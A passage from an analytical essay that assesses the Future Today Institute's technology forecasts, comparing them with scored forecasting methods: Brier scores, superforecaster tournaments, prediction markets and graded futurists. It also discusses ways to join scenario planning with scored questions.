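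Webb's reputation for predicting the rise of AI in general is harder to test. The prediction was hardly bold by 2018, when the institute opened its AI chapter with Google's chief executive comparing AI to electricity and fire. But the institute also wrote in that chapter that AI was in its ninth year on the list, and traced one entry back to an idea called "anticipatory computing" in the 2010 edition. If the institute forecast in 2010, in specific enough terms, that AI would transform business, that would be much better evidence of foresight than anything in the later reports.

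### AI that acts

In her 2024 talk, Webb said that AI would move from predicting speech to predicting actions, through what she called large action models. According to Silicon Hills News, she expected these models to need data from many sensors. The data would come from "connectables", a network of wearables and other smart devices, including "face computers" such as smart glasses. She also expected people to give AI broad concepts instead of precise prompts.

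The general direction was right. AI agents now use computers, write and test software, and work for hours towards a goal that a person describes in a few sentences. Others also expected this. Bill Gates published an essay on agents in November 2023, and the start-up Rabbit advertised a "large action model" in January 2024, two months before Webb's talk.

The forecast has been less accurate about the specific mechanism. Most agents are language models that developers have connected to software tools and trained further on tasks such as coding, which did not require a record of how people move through their homes. Sensor data may matter more for robots, and some robotics companies collect video from cameras that people wear while doing chores, so this part of the forecast could still prove more accurate. But in 2024 it could have led a company to invest in sensors when it would have been more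 useful to organise its documents and software so that an agent could work with them.

Webb warned that many new AI devices would seem unnecessary or odd until the market settled. Humane stopped selling its small AI computer, which clipped to a shirt, in February 2025, less than a year after launch. The institute still focused on sensors in 2025, when it made "living intelligence" a main theme.

### How the institute reviews its own forecasts

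The *2018 Tech Trends Report* explicitly reviews one earlier forecast. The institute wrote that in 2011 it had predicted that within five years people would begin to sign in with a combination of biometrics and gestures instead of passwords, and it concluded that "our timing was correct."

That verdict is generous. The five-year deadline ran out in 2016, but the best-known example in the entry is the face recognition on Apple's iPhone X, a phone that went on sale in November 2017. Another example, Mastercard's system for approving payments with a selfie, fits the deadline better. The institute doesn't quote the original forecast, so a reader can't tell how much of it the examples satisfy. Few of the examples clearly involve a gesture. Webb made a bolder version of the forecast at SXSW in 2018. Lorek reported her saying that passwords and fingerprint scans would both disappear within a decade,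 replaced by face recognition. That forecast is due in 2028, and fingerprint readers are still standard on many phones.

The institute does not appear to have published a systematic review of its forecasts that includes the misses. The closest thing in the 2018 edition is a count of the years each trend has been on the list, which the institute presents as an indication of how the trend is evolving. The count shows how long the institute has followed a trend, but a trend can stay on the list for years because the predicted change still hasn't happened. Voice interfaces for news and books were in their sixth year on the list when the institute predicted that half of all interactions would soon be spoken.

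## Comparing the record with forecasting that is scored

Whether three right answers out of twelve is a good result depends on how well others would have done on the same questions. Nobody has put the institute's claims to a panel of forecasters, so there is no direct comparison. But researchers have checked forecasts by experts, markets and other futurists, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy to expect.

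### How scoring works

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that does not happen scores 0.64. Saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time.

Squaring the errors penalizes exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, while one who says 100% to sound impressive will average a worse 0.30. Conference speakers probably have the opposite incentive, to sound more certain than they should.

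Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but a well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, that forecaster is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

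The twelve claims have no Brier score because the institute gave no probabilities with them. Six had a clear result, three right and three wrong. If the institute had given each of the six an 80% chance, its score would be 0.34. At 60% it would be 0.26.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to establish scoring as the standard for forecasters. He collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and published the results in 2005. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) write in *A Better Crystal Ball* that the experts had trouble beating random guesses about world events. Events they were 100% certain would happen did so only 80% of the time. Experts who were surest they understood the forces behind politics did worse than more curious and open-minded ones.

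Arc Digital adds that the experts with the biggest media presence were the least accurate, perhaps because the media prefer a striking story to a good track record. This is a reason not to treat fame as a sign of accuracy, but it is not evidence about Webb, because Tetlock studied political experts before she founded the institute.

IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, later held a forecasting tournament with precise questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that the agency had hoped teams would beat the crowd's simple average by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. His team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. He recruited open-minded volunteers who were good with numbers, trained them to think in probabilities and put them in groups. The best, known as superforecasters, looked up how often similar events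 had happened and kept revising their estimates. Scoblic and Tetlock report that superforecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information, though Tetlock is describing his own team.

They also acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Many of the institute's claims look at least that far ahead, and its 2025 table of time bands extends to ten years. The tournaments therefore give good reason to doubt anyone, including Webb, who sounds confident about the world of 2028, but they don't show that anyone could have described it better than she did in 2018.

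### What prediction markets can and can't price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a 70% probability. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested the accuracy of these probabilities using 353 million trades from two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Accuracy varied by subject, and political prices were too close to 50%. Le estimates that a 75-cent price on Kalshi meant a probability of about 69% for weather and 89% for politics.

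Prices also became less reliable further from the event. In the last hour they needed almost no correction on average, but more than a month ahead, a 70-cent price corresponded to a probability of about 75%. These errors are modest, but "more than a month" is the longest period in Le's analysis, and most of what a trend report covers is much further ahead.

Thin trading is another limit. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) sorted through about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges and judged that only 6,797 could be useful to anyone besides the bettors. About 90% of the money on Kalshi goes on sport. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, and the useful markets have not become more accurate since early 2025. The author runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which may compete with these markets, but the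 examples are persuasive. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived and caused a surge in German cases, one of these markets put the chance of that surge at 3%.

Traders in prediction markets have bet about $25 million on AI, mainly on which company will have the top model on a certain date. Some of these markets last a week and depend on a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. Webb's forecast about large action models implied that companies should invest in sensors, but these markets would not have helped a company decide in 2024 whether to do so.

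### Scored forecasters also misjudged AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation that studies forecasting, held a tournament on threats to humanity for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages between June and October, participants gave probabilities and tried to persuade each other. The institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what happened in AI.

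| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts missed badly. Scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gets 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The institute's forecast that half of all interactions with machines would be spoken by 2023 was hardly worse. However, the scored forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the institute tended to be too early when it gave a date.

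The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so expecting everything to happen sooner would not have fixed the problem. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such algorithms. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not clearly beat the algorithm that continued the trend. This comparison matters for a trend report because the technology behind each of the institute's three successes was already visible in January 2018. Someone who assumed then that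 existing AI research would keep improving might have got them too.

An error in timing may also not affect a forecast's score. For *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 277 experts answered questions in August and September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That forecast scores 0.16 if this happens at any point before the deadline, so an expert who expected it within a year and one who expected it in 2039 would get the same score if both said 60%.

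Scoring showed how large the tournament's mistakes were, though it did not prevent them. The organisation published the numbers itself. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the organisation asked its panel to update a forecast from the previous summer. The Future Today Institute's readers have had nothing comparable.

### How other futurists did

The most relevant comparison might be with other futurists, who also make sweeping claims about distant years. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, graded predictions by several of them in 2022. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the names himself, and looked for predictions old enough to check. He graded these as written, counting near misses as misses and excluding statements that something "may" happen.

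Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts accelerating technological change, got 4 out of 59 predictions right, or 7%, though he is often said to be 86% accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu found the predictions of John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, too vague to score. Luu did not grade Webb.

Naisbitt's method was perhaps the closest to the institute's. He looked for trends by measuring how much space newspapers gave to each subject, and the institute's sources include media coverage. Luu thought Naisbitt gave a better general sense of the future than nearly all the others, but warned that vague predictions are much easier to get roughly right. Both points could apply to a trend report, but someone would have to grade one to find out.

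Luu's percentages depend heavily on his scoring rules. He discusses an earlier assessment of Kurzweil in which several volunteers rated 105 predictions. One way of combining their ratings makes 12% of the predictions true, while Luu's way makes 3% true. In his own assessment, Luu was the only grader, read only about half of Kaku's book, and took his Kurzweil predictions from a Wikipedia list that leaves many out. For contrast, he included some more accurate forecasters, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%. But he chose them from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

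The institute's results would change just as much. Ten of the twelve claims have a verdict, and three of those are right. That is 30% if partly right claims count as misses, compared with Dixon's 10%. None of the three had a deadline, and Luu declined to score a set of Microsoft memos partly for that reason. If he left out every claim without a date, only the claims about voice, robots and self-driving cars would remain. None of those was fully right, so the score would be 0%. With so few claims, neither figure shows whether Webb is better or worse than the futurists Luu graded.

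### Is accuracy the wrong test?

A defender of strategic foresight could object to all these comparisons, with an argument like this:

1. Foresight prepares people for several possible futures and does not predict one.
2. Its value lies in the better decisions people make as a result.
3. Accuracy is therefore the wrong test.

Scenarios can be useful practice even if the events they describe never happen. Scoblic and Tetlock explain that Herman Kahn wanted his stories about nuclear war to give planners "ersatz experience" of something nobody had lived through. But the institute also made predictions, whatever the purpose of the reports they appeared in. It forecast that companies would sell 345 million wearable devices by the end of 2018, and Webb put percentages on her scenarios.

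The premise about decisions is also reasonable, but good decisions depend on likelihoods. Suppose preparing for a change costs a company $1 million and would save it $10 million if the change came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. So a report can be worth its price even if most of the changes it describes don't happen, which supports the defence. But the company needs to know whether the chance is nearer 3% or 30%, because it can't spend $1 million on each of several hundred trends. A low hit rate would not count against the institute if it had told readers to expect one.

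Scenarios can also leave out how likely each outcome is. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described four futures for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. Scoblic and Tetlock object that a government can hardly prepare for all of them and needs some idea of which is most likely.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. Accuracy is a fair test of a claim about where a company should invest, even if it is the wrong test of an exercise that reveals, say, that the company depends on a single supplier. If foresight is valuable because it improves decisions, researchers can try to measure that improvement directly.

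### Do companies that prepare do better?

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) compared companies' foresight practices in 2008 with their results in 2015. Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed managers at large European multinationals in 2008 and received usable answers about 83 companies. They estimated how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and changeable its market was, and compared that with how developed its foresight practices were. They called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its need, which was true of 36% of the sample.

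Vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16%, against an industry average of 12%, which is the source of the widely quoted 33% advantage. The "200%" in the study's conclusion comes from market value, which had grown by 75% since 2008 for vigilant companies and by 25% for the whole sample. Companies with more foresight than they needed lost 6% of their market value on average.

These differences are large, but the samples are small. Rohrbeck and Kum had profit figures for 70 companies and market values for only 42. In one comparison, the vigilant group has about 20 members, since one company makes up 5% of it. They treated any difference above 15% as "significant" instead of running a statistical test. With groups this small, a few unusual companies could produce such a gap by chance.

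It is also unclear whether foresight caused the better results, since well-run companies might have both good foresight and good profits. Rohrbeck and Kum checked for this and found that in 2008 the top performers were, on average, less prepared than the weakest ones. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but suggests another, that companies starting from a bad year tend to recover anyway. Recovery could explain why some vigilant companies moved up, but it less easily explains why the group ended above its industry average. The study did not control for research spending or ownership, which Rohrbeck and Kum recommend for future work. They also looked for evidence of causation in individual companies, but they picked ones that already fitted their theory.

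The study provides some evidence, though not conclusive, that preparation helps companies. It provides little evidence about trend reports, because Rohrbeck and Kum measured 35 features of how a company works, such as whether its employees share information and question basic assumptions, and downloading the institute's report would change few of them. A better test of the institute would be to give its workshops to randomly chosen divisions of a client and compare their later decisions with those of the other divisions.

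### Joining scenarios to scored questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining the two methods. Planners write scenarios as usual, then work out what signs would appear in the next year or two if each scenario were coming true. They turn those signs into a cluster of precise questions, and forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes the test, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague.

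Their questions for RAND's "Triumphant China" included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. This is some evidence that China was not on the fastest route to being triumphant in 2050, though it doesn't rule out that outcome.

The same approach would work for the "post-search internet", Webb's example of a convergence, in which people put their questions to AI systems instead of a search engine. The question "Will there be a post-search internet by the end of 2028?" fails the clairvoyance test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether an AI answer at the top of a Google results page counts as search. A publisher that gets most of its readers from search might have to decide whether to spend more on newsletters. It could write one scenario in which AI answers replace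 most visits from search and another in which search still brings in most of its readers, then choose some signposts. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if AI answers replace search | Chance of "yes" if search keeps its place |
|---|---|---|
| Will Alphabet report lower revenue from Google search for 2027 than for 2026? | 50% | 10% |
| Will search engines send the publisher less than half as many visits in June 2027 as in June 2026? | 60% | 15% |
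| Will AI companies provide more than 5% of the publisher's revenue in 2027? | 30% | 10% |

Suppose the publisher first gives the AI scenario a 40% chance. Its forecast for the Alphabet question is 26%, which is 40% of 50% plus 60% of 10%. If Alphabet reports a fall, the chance of the AI scenario rises to 77%, because 20 of those 26 percentage points came from it. If it doesn't, the chance drops to 27%. The publisher could decide in advance to move money into newsletters once that chance passes 60%. It would also get a Brier score for each question, and after a few dozen questions it would know whether to trust its estimates.

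The publisher should not treat the three answers as independent, since a fall in visits and a fall in Google's revenue could have the same cause. The publisher could also leave out the question that turns out to matter most. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a varied cluster of questions, including some that could disprove the favoured scenario, because people tend to see confirmation of a story they have already imagined.

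Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman have since developed the idea for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break each scenario into the forces behind it, choose questions by how much the answers would help a decision, and revisit the scenarios when a result surprises them. They describe the approach as exploratory.

Good probabilities are also getting easier to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its forecasting test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking, and a firm that has followed hundreds of trends for nearly two decades should be well placed to do that.
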